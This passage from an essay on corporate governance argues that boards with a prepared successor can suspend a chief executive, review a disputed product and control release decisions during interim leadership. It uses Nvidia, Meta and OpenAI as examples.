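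### What a successor can do for product safety

Directors with a ready successor have options besides firing the chief executive or giving in. They can suspend the chief executive for a month and have the successor run the company while outside engineers examine a disputed product. A deputy who has managed products can also tell them whether the chief executive's account of the risks is complete. With a finance executive as interim leader, Nvidia's directors would have had less help judging a flaw in a chip.

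The successor's own views matter as much as their competence. If the deputy would launch the same product, replacing the chief executive would not stop it. Leaders who help choose their successors also tend to favor people who agree with them. Directors could ask candidates how they would have handled a past dispute and which test results would make them cancel a launch. They could also give a candidate practice by letting them make the final decision on releasing a minor product.

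An emergency plan should specify who decides on releases while the company has an interim leader. When Huang resigned, Jones promised that Nvidia's product roadmap would "continue without interruption." That reassured customers, and nothing was wrong with the roadmap. After a dismissal over safety, the same promise would defeat the purpose of the dismissal. An interim chief executive who hopes for the permanent job may also be reluctant to start by delaying the company's most important product.

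Succession planning is slow, and it cannot help where a founder can vote out the board, as at Meta. A company with a founder it cannot yet replace may do better to give a committee the power to halt a single release, as OpenAI has done.
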